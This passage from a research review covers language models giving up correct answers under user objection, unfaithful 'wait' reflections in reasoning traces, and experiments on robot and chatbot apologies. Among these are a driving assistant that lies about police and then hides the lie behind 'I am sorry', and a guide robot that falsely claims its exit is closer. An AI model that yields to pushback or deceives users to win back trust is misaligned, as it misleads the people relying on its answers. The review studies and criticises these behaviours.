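|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 points |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 points |

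Longer replies mostly increased self-correction and had little effect on capitulation. For Qwen3 8B, a wrong answer was at least 1.7 times as likely to change as a right one when the reply was short, and at least 3.4 times as likely when it was long. After the same words from the user, a change of answer was therefore much stronger evidence that the first answer was wrong when the model had room to work through the question. This may help explain why the model in Tran's study corrected so few of its wrong answers after a bare objection, since that study asked for short answers and gave the model no options to choose from.

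Letting a model write a long reply doesn't guarantee a benefit. Even with long replies, OLMo-2 7B had a small estimated loss on the ARC questions, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Low confidence also doesn't explain all the remaining capitulation. With long replies, Qwen3 4B still gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability.

OLMo-2's results also suggest when a concession becomes a change of mind. When Lee made it choose an option immediately after the objection on MMLU, it never changed its answer. When it could write freely, it opened most replies with a concession and abandoned some of its right answers. So it apparently still preferred its old answer when it wrote "You're right". The concession may even have helped cause the later change, because a model continues from what it has already written, but Lee didn't test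 this.

He tested whether capitulation and self-correction share an internal cause. He trained a probe only on wrong answers, to separate those the model would correct from those it would keep, and then applied it to right answers. With short replies, the probe helped to predict capitulation in all three models. With long replies, it added no predictive power beyond the model's initial confidence. This suggests that a model has one general tendency to switch answers when it has no room to reason, but capitulates and corrects itself for different reasons when it can work through the question.

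This makes capitulation hard to remove by steering. When Qwen3 4B had to answer without reasoning, one steering setting cut capitulation from 6.1% to zero but also cut self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then tried steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right, which improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Steering with perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have improved it by 6.9 points, so the main obstacle was telling right answers from wrong ones.

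### "Wait, that's wrong"

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, often with phrases such as "Wait, let me check that." Readers who can see this text may take these phrases for self-correction. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports a search of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's output for words that signal reconsideration, in which "wait" made up about 97% of the matches. A word that common can't by itself show whether the model corrected a mistake or was just writing in its usual style.

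In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answers when they reflect. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight models and marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflections from one possible answer to the next left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

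The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what they should do if the purpose is to catch mistakes. But Kang and colleagues counted only reflection that came after a complete answer, so a model that noticed and corrected a slip halfway through its first calculation would have appeared to get its first answer right.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines cases where models change approach partway through their reasoning. This happened in about 6% of more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from small models. In maths, solutions with a shift were usually less accurate. Qwen2.5 7B got 28% of them right, compared with 66% of solutions without one.

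Hard problems could explain this, since they provoke both changes of plan and wrong answers. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap for the smallest model from 18 points to 8. On cryptic crosswords, changes of plan had no clear effect. In maths at least, "Wait" in the middle of a solution was a better sign that the model was struggling than that it had found the right approach.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model try again after a line beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that began with more than about half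 its answers right would have lost accuracy.

Even a correct reflection may have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in one step of a model's working and measured how much its confidence in its final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too, and averaged the two effects. They called the step decorative if the average was 0.005 or less.

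By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of maths problems were decorative, as were over 30% of those written by the far larger Kimi-K2.6. Some were harmlessly redundant, as when a model confirms a sum it has already done correctly. But in some cases the researchers had put errors into the earlier steps, and the model wrote out a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues recovered the right answer in up to about half of these cases by steering the model to use what it had written in its check.

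## Do apologies restore trust in robots?

An apology can change how much people trust a machine even if the machine is no more reliable afterwards. Many experiments on this use robots, whose mistakes are easy to stage and for participants to notice. These experiments draw much of their theory from research on how people regain each other's trust, including a well-known study of a job applicant.

### An accountant's wrong tax return

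Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter says the applicant's last employer reported that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. Depending on the version, she allegedly did this because she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a competence violation) or on purpose (an integrity violation). The applicant then either takes responsibility, apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies the allegation and blames office politics.

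Students rated the job candidate's integrity on a scale from 1 to 7. When she was accused of ignorance, she scored 5.32 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When she was accused of dishonesty, she scored 2.73 if she apologised and 4.39 if she denied it. The students' willingness to hire her followed the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people judge ability and honesty. A good accountant can make a bad mistake, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so one deliberate falsehood is strong evidence of dishonesty. When the applicant apologizes, she confirms that she did what the recruiter described, but also signals that she means to do better. Confirming a mistake does her little harm, so the apology helps overall, but the promise to reform can't make up for the harm of confirming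 a fraud.

The apology for ignorance made her seem more honest, but it hardly affected how competent she seemed. Her competence score was 4.56 when she apologised and 4.46 when she denied the mistake.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent before they rated her. These were her integrity scores:

| Accusation and ruling | She had apologised | She had denied it |
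|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Ignorance, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Dishonesty, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Dishonesty, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Kim and colleagues were worried that, in the third row, an applicant who had cheated and lied about it seemed no less honest to students than one who had cheated and confessed. Students were still much less willing to hire the one who lied (2.82 against 4.07). In the second row, the applicant had apologised for a mistake she never made, and students who knew this rated her integrity about as highly as if she had truthfully denied it. This is the closest human parallel here to a chatbot apologising for a right answer, although the chatbot's user often doesn't know the answer was right.

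Later experiments on trust between people have consistently found the same split between competence and integrity, according to Fuoli. Researchers then tested whether this split also holds for machines.

### A robot that breaks its promise

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players occasionally received a power-up that could either score extra points or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but then froze it during that round.

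Echo then exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made the broken promise look accidental or deliberate. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied pressing the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could retaliate.

| What Echo did | Participants who froze Echo in return | Agreement that Echo had lied (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
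| Blundered and apologised | 3 of 21 | 5.05 |
| Blundered and denied it | 6 of 21 | not reported separately |
| Gloated and apologised | 6 of 20 | 6.50 |
| Gloated and denied it | 12 of 20 | 5.05 |

Participants retaliated less after an apology than after a denial, for both blunders and betrayals, which doesn't fit the pattern for accountants. The trust questionnaire at the end of the game fitted it better. After a blunder, participants trusted Echo more if it had apologised (3.54 out of 7) than if it had denied the blunder (2.73). After a betrayal, they trusted Echo slightly more if it had denied the betrayal, but that difference could easily be chance.

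The last column of the table shows a problem with using trust as a measure of honesty. The gloating Echo that apologised told the truth: "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." The gloating Echo that denied pressing the button told a second lie straight after its broken promise. Yet after the apology, participants agreed more strongly that Echo had lied than they did after the denial. The apology reminded them of the broken promise, and may have removed any doubt that Echo had acted deliberately.

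Every participant heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment can't show whether the apology restored trust or the denial reduced it. Even the best score, 3.54, is below the middle of the scale.

In other robot experiments, too, deliberate harm was harder to repair. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error restored participants' belief in their partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. Denial has worked less well for robots than for accountants. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology did, after both competence and integrity violations.

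### A lie behind "I'm sorry"

Echo's participants could see what it had done. *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) tested what happens when people know that a robot told them something false but not that it did so on purpose. In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in person had to rush a friend to hospital, knowing that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, the car's robotic assistant said its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under 20 miles an hour.

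There were no police. At the hospital, participants learned this and asked the assistant why it had given them false information. They then read one of five replies:

- an apology for deceiving them,
- an emotional apology that begged forgiveness for deceiving them,
- an apology for deceiving them, with the explanation that the assistant had expected them to drive recklessly because they were upset,
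- "I am sorry", with no mention of deception,
- a message that they had arrived, with no apology and no admission.

None of the replies fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" restored the most. Among the three that admitted the deception, the one with an explanation did best.

Rogers, Webber and Howard suggest that people assume a machine's false statements are malfunctions unless told otherwise. If so, a participant who read only "I am sorry" would blame a fault such as a bad sensor, and would mistake the assistant's lie, an integrity violation, for a competence violation. Kim and colleagues found that apologies work for competence violations.

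The assistant had told the same lie about the police in every version, so that lie can't explain the differences in trust. Participants trusted the assistant more after an apology that hid the lie than after the ones that admitted it. An assistant with a broken sensor could also have said "I am sorry", so participants couldn't tell from those words whether it had lied or malfunctioned. A designer who chose replies by how much trust they restored would choose the one that hid the lie from users.

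The three full admissions told participants that the assistant had lied, which the short apology left out, and it is reasonable to trust an assistant less after learning that it lies. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer dishonest apologies. Participants who read the short apology never found out about the lie, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had. The accountant's case suggests they might have reacted badly, since students were much less willing to hire her when a ruling showed that her denial of fraud was false.

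The danger was also imaginary, the assistant lied only once, and participants rated their trust immediately afterwards. The lie was arguably meant to keep the driver safe, and people may be less forgiving of a machine that lies for its own or its maker's benefit.

### Choosing the moment

Trust ratings also don't show whether people will rely on a robot again. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, measured this with a simulated fire. Online participants followed a guide robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. The robot led some there directly and took the others on a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or find their own way, for instance to a marked exit nearby.

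After a direct trip, 71% followed the robot. After a detour, only 24% did.

Some participants who had been on the detour saw the robot apologise in a speech bubble, either on arrival at the meeting room ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") or during the fire. The apology on arrival had no statistically reliable effect. Participants who saw the apology during the fire followed the robot about as often as those it had guided directly. A promise to be a better guide also worked during the fire but not before.

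Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should save its apology for the next time it needs someone's trust. Their evidence is stronger for promises than for apologies. In direct comparisons, later promises worked reliably better than earlier ones, but the difference between later and earlier apologies could have been chance. Only 34 people remained in each apology group after the researchers left out everyone who couldn't identify what the robot had said.

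The robot also regained trust without apologising, by telling participants during the fire, "This exit is closer." Its exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants didn't check, and they followed the robot significantly more often than when it said nothing. An empty speech bubble had no reliable effect, so the message didn't work just by attracting attention.

Neither the apology nor the claim about the exit gave participants evidence that the robot had become a better guide. Both worked when people had to decide quickly and couldn't easily test what the robot told them. A chatbot that apologises and gives a new answer in the same message is also apologising just as the user has to decide whether to trust it, though usually not in an emergency.

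### After the third mistake

Machines often make more than one mistake, and an apology may become less effective each time it is repeated. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan tested this in a virtual warehouse. A robot picks ten boxes, and a human partner checks each serial number against a screen. The robot sometimes brings the wrong box, which slows the team down and can lose it points. After each mistake it apologises, denies the mistake, explains it or promises to do better.

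In one of these experiments, which had 240 participants, a robot responded to its mistakes with an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. After three mistakes, none of these had fully repaired its trustworthiness (World Economic Forum, *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, 2023). *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) adds that this was true of both its perceived ability and integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well.

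Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether the first apology worked better than the third. In another experiment, Esterwood and Robert measured trust after every mistake and found that the robot's responses made a significant difference only after the second mistake. That is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the first apology works and later ones lose their effect.

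*When Robots Say No* (2025) also raises the possibility that people did not have time to regain their trust before the next mistake. With three mistakes in ten boxes, there were only a few successes in between. But the test is realistic for chatbots, which can make several mistakes in one conversation.

Promises carry an extra risk because the robot may break them. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a broken promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler responses did. Many chatbot apologies include a promise, such as to be more careful from now on, and the user can soon see whether the chatbot keeps it.

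Apologies would presumably stop working if a robot failed often enough. After the first mistake, a participant in the warehouse may reasonably think the robot was unlucky. By the third, the robot has picked the wrong box three times in nine, and apologies don't change that record.

### People who think a robot can feel

Perhaps apologies have mixed results because people disagree about what kind of mind a robot has. In another version of the warehouse task, 400 online participants first met the robot in a short training exercise and rated its capacity for *conscious experience*, such as having emotions, and for *intentional agency*, such as planning and pursuing goals.

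Each of the five groups had 80 people. In one group, the robot made no mistakes. In the other four, it brought the wrong box three times, and then either stayed silent, apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), promised to do better, or denied the mistake and suggested that something else must have gone wrong. Participants rated their trust before and after each mistake.

Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could have experiences. How well people thought it could plan and pursue goals made no detectable difference. Apologies still worked after repeated mistakes for people who thought the robot had a great deal of conscious experience.

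One explanation is that "sorry" seems sincere only to people who believe the robot can be sorry. Moral sincerity, which Magnus and colleagues say chatbots lack, would then matter to whether an apology works, even if people are wrong to believe the robot has it. But denials also worked better on the same people, although the robot had brought the wrong box. These participants may have been more willing to believe whatever the robot told them, rather than especially moved by remorse. The researchers didn't assign people's beliefs about the robot's mind, so some other difference between participants could explain both results.

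If the pattern is real, it limits how many people a robot's apology will work on, because, as Kureha noted, people generally resist the idea that robots have feelings. It also gives designers a dubious incentive to make machines seem to feel things they don't, since that could make their apologies more effective.

### How much trust comes back

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) shows which kinds of trust an apology restores. In the experiment, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and, in a separate task, counted the bricks in storage. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

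In the delivery task, average trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 after a success to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the lost trust. In the counting task, the recovery was 38%.

Most of this recovery was in ratings of the robot's warmth and communication. In the delivery task, these rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s, above their level before the robot had done anything. Ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This is broadly sensible, because an apology shows that the robot can communicate but not that it can make the delivery. The accountant's apology similarly improved her apparent integrity far more than her apparent competence. A single trust score can hide this difference and make it seem that people believe the robot has become more reliable.

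Every participant saw the apology, so Naderi and colleagues can't separate its effect from recovery in trust that would have happened anyway. People may become less annoyed within a few minutes, or may give kinder ratings when they answer the same questions again. To measure what an apology adds, researchers need a comparison group whose robot fails and does nothing to repair trust.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether a robot's apology restores trust. When Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed them in *Having The Right Attitude*, three had found that apologies repaired trust and three had found that they didn't. In 2025, the same researchers published a meta-analysis that pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study had a comparison group in which the robot didn't try to repair trust. According to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi,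 2025), apologies and explanations were the most effective responses, but the overall effect of trying to repair trust was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

That average includes denials and other weak responses, so apologies alone may do somewhat better than it suggests. It also combines different robots, tasks and kinds of failure, so it could hide a few situations where an apology matters a great deal, perhaps including the simulated fire. Still, the evidence doesn't support the common belief that a good apology will win back most of the trust a robot has lost. Practical amends may do more. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective response to a robot's repeated violations, which fits Ohtsubo and Watanabe's finding that people take an apology more seriously when the person apologizing gives something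 up to make it.

The small effect is disappointing for designers, but it should reassure anyone worried about manipulation, because it suggests that an apology usually can't do much to make people rely on a bad robot. However, nearly all of these participants knew that the robot had failed, and could weigh the failure against its apology. When a chatbot apologises for a right answer and replaces it with a wrong one, the user may think it has corrected a mistake and not realise that it has failed.

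## What do people think of a chatbot that apologises or corrects itself?

Users can see when a robot brings the wrong box, but they may not know a chatbot has said something false until someone corrects it, because a false statement can look just like a true one. Their opinion of the chatbot could therefore depend on who makes the correction.

### A chatbot called Drew

For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. Drew asked how their day was going and mentioned that it liked Italian food. The conversation then turned to health, and Drew stated a common myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the myth and chatted a little longer before receiving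 a correction.

A third of them received it from Drew, a third from a web page, and a third from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, which Sen and Lee presented as an expert. Both chatbots repeated the claim, asked for participants' reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reconsider.

All three corrections worked about equally well. On a 7-point scale, belief in the myth fell by 2.79 points when Drew corrected itself, 3.00 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 2.61 when the web page did, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. But participants thought better of Drew when it corrected itself.

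| Who corrected Drew's error | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Participants gave much the same reasons for this as they might give for respecting a person. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements "makes him appear more honest". Another concluded that Drew learns and updates its sources when it is wrong. When someone else corrected Drew, some participants turned against it. One decided that it had been so friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* describes this kind of reaction as a spillover, in which a failure of competence also damages people's belief in a chatbot's integrity.

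Drew had not actually checked anything, because Sen and Lee had scripted both the myth and the correction. A language model, GPT-4o, supplied only the small talk. Until the correction, Drew was the same program in all three groups, so the 0.8-point difference in trustworthiness can't reflect a difference in how honest or accurate it was.

The participants' reasoning had some basis. Drew corrected itself before anyone had objected, and Yang and Jia found that unprompted retractions by real models can be strong evidence of an error. A chatbot that really looks for its own mistakes probably deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But participants couldn't tell whether Drew was looking for mistakes or following a script, and the experiment gave them no reason to wonder.

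### Who gets credit for a correction

Participants may have rated Drew highly for giving a clear, well-supported explanation rather than for being honest. They rated Dr. Kerry's trustworthiness at 5.29 and its expertise at 5.59, so whichever chatbot delivered the correction scored between 5.2 and 5.6, while Drew scored between 4.7 and 4.8 when others corrected it. Sen and Lee could test this explanation by having Drew correct a myth that someone else had stated.

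However, people don't always trust an AI more for correcting an error. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant visibly caught and corrected a human academic adviser's errors. Participants rated their experience lower when the adviser had made an error, but their trust did not shift towards the AI that corrected it. They mostly judged the human adviser they were dealing with. In Sen and Lee's experiment, participants had only chatbots to judge.

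Sen and Lee's data support the claim that people trusted the chatbot, Drew, more when it corrected itself than when others corrected it. The data do not establish their broader conclusion that self-correction repairs an error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Every participant heard a myth and a correction and rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end, so the study did not measure how much they would have trusted Drew if it had made no mistake. The published statistics imply that the main comparisons included about 102 people, and the true difference in trustworthiness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

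Sen and Lee cite a 2024 study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. One of Drew's participants wrote that a little misinformation made the bot "feel more real". If this is generally true, a developer could improve a chatbot's ratings by planting small mistakes for it to correct.

Rapport also mattered when Drew corrected itself. In that group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 15% of the variation). The other two groups showed almost no such relationship. Sen and Lee think that people who felt close to Drew engaged more seriously with its reasons, and they advise designers to build rapport before a correction is needed. But every correction in the experiment was true, so we don't know whether these participants would have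 engaged as seriously with a false one and rejected it.

A prompt correction also has practical value. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. They trusted it more if it told them about its mistakes than if it did nothing, and telling them early tended to work better. Someone building a car can use an early warning to fix a misplaced brick before adding more on top. The result seems to conflict with Robinette and colleagues' advice that a robot should save its apology until it next needs someone's trust, but their robot was apologising for a detour, which left people with nothing to fix.

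### Three apologies to Alice

In ordinary use, a chatbot usually corrects itself because the user has complained. Ashktorab and colleagues studied this by having 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the second, the chatbot recommends an article on mindfulness that doesn't exist. In the third, it gives the wrong time for her reservation.

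After each complaint, participants chose between two possible replies. Both gave Alice the same correct information, but with different apologies:

- a *rote* apology, which was just "I'm sorry",
- an *empathic* apology, which began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the trouble that the mistake could cause,
- an *explanatory* apology, which said "I'm sorry" and gave a cause, such as failing to account for a difference in time zones.

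Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall, but not overwhelmingly. Going by the published percentages, they chose it in about 60% of the comparisons that included it, compared with 49% for the empathic apology and 41% for the rote one.

The preference also depended on the mistake. For the reservation, participants clearly preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one, and clearly preferred the empathic one to the rote one, a plain "I'm sorry". For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology to both of the others, and the explanatory one did no better than the rote one. For the invented article, the explanatory apology again ranked first, but none of the differences was statistically reliable.

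When people chose an explanatory apology, about half said they appreciated being told what had gone wrong. When they rejected one, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame. The explanation for the career advice was especially open to this second complaint because it mentioned stereotypes in the chatbot's training data. The more popular empathic apology said that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices, but not why the chatbot had stereotyped Alice.

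An explanation can help a user who can check it or act on it. Alice could confirm the time of her booking, and a user who learns that a chatbot doesn't verify its references can start looking them up. But Alice couldn't tell whether the chatbot had overlooked the time zone or had only offered a likely cause. The politician Brian likewise gained trust by describing an investigation that nobody else could inspect.

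The invented article troubled people most. They were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after this mistake than after the wrong reservation time. Several said so forcefully, and one wrote, "An incorrect citation is a big deal." Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no familiar model for such an error, because a person who invented a reference would probably be lying, and habitual liars seldom apologise freely when caught. A language model can invent a reference through incompetence, but readers may see it as a breach of integrity. Kim and colleagues found that an apology for dishonesty hurt the accountant more than it helped her, which may be why no apology to Alice stood out here.

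Few participants thought that the chatbot had feelings. On average they rated its human-like mental capacities, such as consciousness and emotions, at 2.39 out of 7, and about two thirds of their written comments stressed what it lacked. Yet people who thought chatbots had less agency, including less ability to understand how others feel, were more likely to choose the empathic apology. In the warehouse robot experiment, apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could have experiences. The two results are compatible, because someone may find a considerate reply more pleasant without trusting the machine more because of it.

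Alice was always right to complain, and the chatbot always answered correctly afterwards. Ashktorab and colleagues deliberately left out errors such as flattery. Their results therefore show which apologies people like when a correction is sound, but not whether people would notice an unsound one. Participants also couldn't choose a reply with no apology. Some might have done so, since 61% of those who chose the rote apology said they liked it because it was short.

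### Saying and doing

People who prefer a chatbot's apology won't necessarily use the chatbot again. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people deal with an online shop's customer-service chatbot that either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. The chatbot then tried one of four remedies or did nothing. Two remedies were modelled on human behaviour, apologising and asking the customer questions about the error. The other two were more technical. A *local explanation* showed how much each part of the customer's message had influenced the chatbot's interpretation, and *counterfactual options* gave the customer alternative choices.

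People trusted the chatbot more after the apology or either technical remedy than after no remedy. Asking questions had no reliable effect. Overall, the human-like and technical remedies worked about equally well. A designer going only by these ratings might choose the apology because it is the easiest to write.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* describes a later experiment by the same researchers, with 261 participants. Human-like and technical remedies again restored stated trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after a technical one. This may be partly because the technical remedy made the chatbot easier to use. In the university's illustration of the apology, the chatbot says "I apologize for my mistake. You're right." A customer who reads that still has to explain the problem again, while one who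 sees three alternatives can press a button.

Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a University of Wisconsin experiment that shows a similar gap between what people say and what they do. In it, 160 students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms with advice from a computer system or a human specialist. At first, they reported equal trust in both. Halfway through the 14 trials, the adviser gave bad advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by about 5%.

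A 2026 paper in *AI & Society* tested whether an apology can prevent this. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, summarises its two experiments in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. Participants estimated weights from images, a task with a right answer, or judged attractiveness, a matter of taste. An AI or a human expert advised them accurately for a while, made an obvious error, and then apologised or did nothing. The researchers measured participants' stated confidence in the advice and how much they followed it.

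They measured the second of these as the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. If someone first guesses 60 kg, hears the adviser say 80 kg and settles on 72 kg, they have moved 12 of the 20 kg towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.6. After the error and the apology, the average weight fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. If the weight in our example fell by the same amounts, and the next estimate was again 20 kg above the participant's own, they would move only 3 kg towards the AI's estimate but about 5 kg towards the human's.

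Participants' stated confidence in the advice showed no such difference between the AI and the human. As in the customer-service experiment, researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed what people did. People who were more confident in the advice also tended to follow it more, but whether an apology seems to work can still depend on whether researchers measure confidence or behaviour.

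A simple apology from the AI restored neither confidence nor reliance. In the customer-service results, by contrast, an apology raised trust, and Drew was warmly received. The difference is probably due partly to the kind of error. A shop's chatbot that misunderstands a request can try again, and Drew gave its users the right answer along with evidence for it. The adviser's bad estimate suggested that its future estimates might also be bad, and an apology didn't rule that out. Consistent with this explanation, people's reliance fell further on the weight task, where an error is plain, than on the attractiveness task. The adviser also had no history of friendly conversation to draw on.

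Abandoning an AI after one mistake isn't always wise. If it had been more accurate than the participant until then, and remained so, following its advice would still improve their estimates. The participant needs information about the AI's accuracy, which better performance can supply. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared an apology, a denial and a promise with an update to the AI model. Sen and Lee report that the update, which let people see that the system had improved, raised trust above its original level.

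### Whose fault was it?

Researchers disagree most about whether an AI should take the blame. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) compared AI agents that accepted the blame for a mistake and apologised sincerely with agents that blamed others. People found the apologetic agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors. This early result came from an online study of only 37 people, so it could easily have overstated the effect or missed differences between users.

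The *AI & Society* experiments found nearly the opposite. In one apology, the AI blamed its own limitations, such as not yet supporting certain features of the image. In another, it blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in the data people had given it. On the weight task, the second apology restored more reliance. It also worked better for the AI than for a human expert, according to OwnYourAI. On the attractiveness task, adding a cause to the apology made no reliable difference to reliance, and it didn't reliably restore confidence on either task.

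One reason for the conflict may be how human the AI seems. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, gave 193 people investment advice from a human-like or machine-like agent. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, the human-like agent regained more trust by blaming itself, and the machine-like agent by blaming something else. A person who admits a limitation may overcome it. If people assume that a machine's abilities are fixed, the same admission leads them to expect more errors, whereas a problem like missing data seems fixable.

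*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* offers a broader version of this explanation, in which an apology works when its account of the failure matches what people expect from the speaker, and can make matters worse when it doesn't. This also fits Alice's case. Many of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants held programmers or users responsible for what a chatbot does, but when the chatbot blamed its training data for a sexist suggestion, some took this as an excuse. Mahmood and colleagues' measures may also have favoured accepting blame, because participants rated how intelligent and likeable an agent seemed, while the *AI & Society* researchers measured whether people took its advice.

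The tone of an apology is a separate choice from where it puts the blame. In *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, Lim, Hong and Schneider (2025) studied the tone of apologies that an AI had written for an organisation in a crisis. They examined perceived sincerity as one way a warm or competent tone might affect trust and forgiveness. The organisation was at fault and the AI only supplied the words, so readers were judging two parties at once, whereas Alice's chatbot was apologising for its own answer.

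The two apologies in the weight-estimation study describe much the same gap, since a tool may fail to support a feature because nobody gave it similar images. If so, both are accurate, and the developer can fairly choose the one that restores more reliance. But the apology that blames missing data would presumably restore just as much reliance if it were false, because participants had no way to check what data the AI had received. The *AI & Society* paper suggests that an AI might sometimes be permitted to blame outside causes for its own fault, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm in a dangerous situation. The robotic driving assistant did something similar when it said only "I am sorry" and let people assume that its sensors had failed.

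## Do people mistake capitulation for honesty?

Experiments on trust repair start with a real failure, because otherwise there is nothing to repair. The warehouse robot had brought the wrong box, Alice's chatbot had given her the wrong time, and Drew had repeated a health myth. These experiments show how people react when a machine admits a mistake it made, but they don't test what happens when a chatbot apologises for a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one, for example by saying that the capital of the United Kingdom is Edinburgh after first saying London.

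The results might still apply to capitulation. A user who believes that the capital is Edinburgh will think the chatbot made a mistake and corrected it when they pointed it out, so the capitulation looks to them like a correction. If people think a chatbot is more honest when it corrects itself, as Drew's users did, they should also think it more honest when it capitulates.

This argument assumes above all that the user can't check the answer. Someone who knows the capital is London and objects only to test the chatbot will not admire it for switching to Edinburgh. The argument also assumes that people give a chatbot as much credit for a correction they demanded as for one it volunteered. But Drew volunteered its correction, and people who confess before anyone accuses them gain more credibility than those who wait. Finally, the argument assumes that users don't suspect the chatbot would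 have agreed with anyone who objected.

### Whether users can tell

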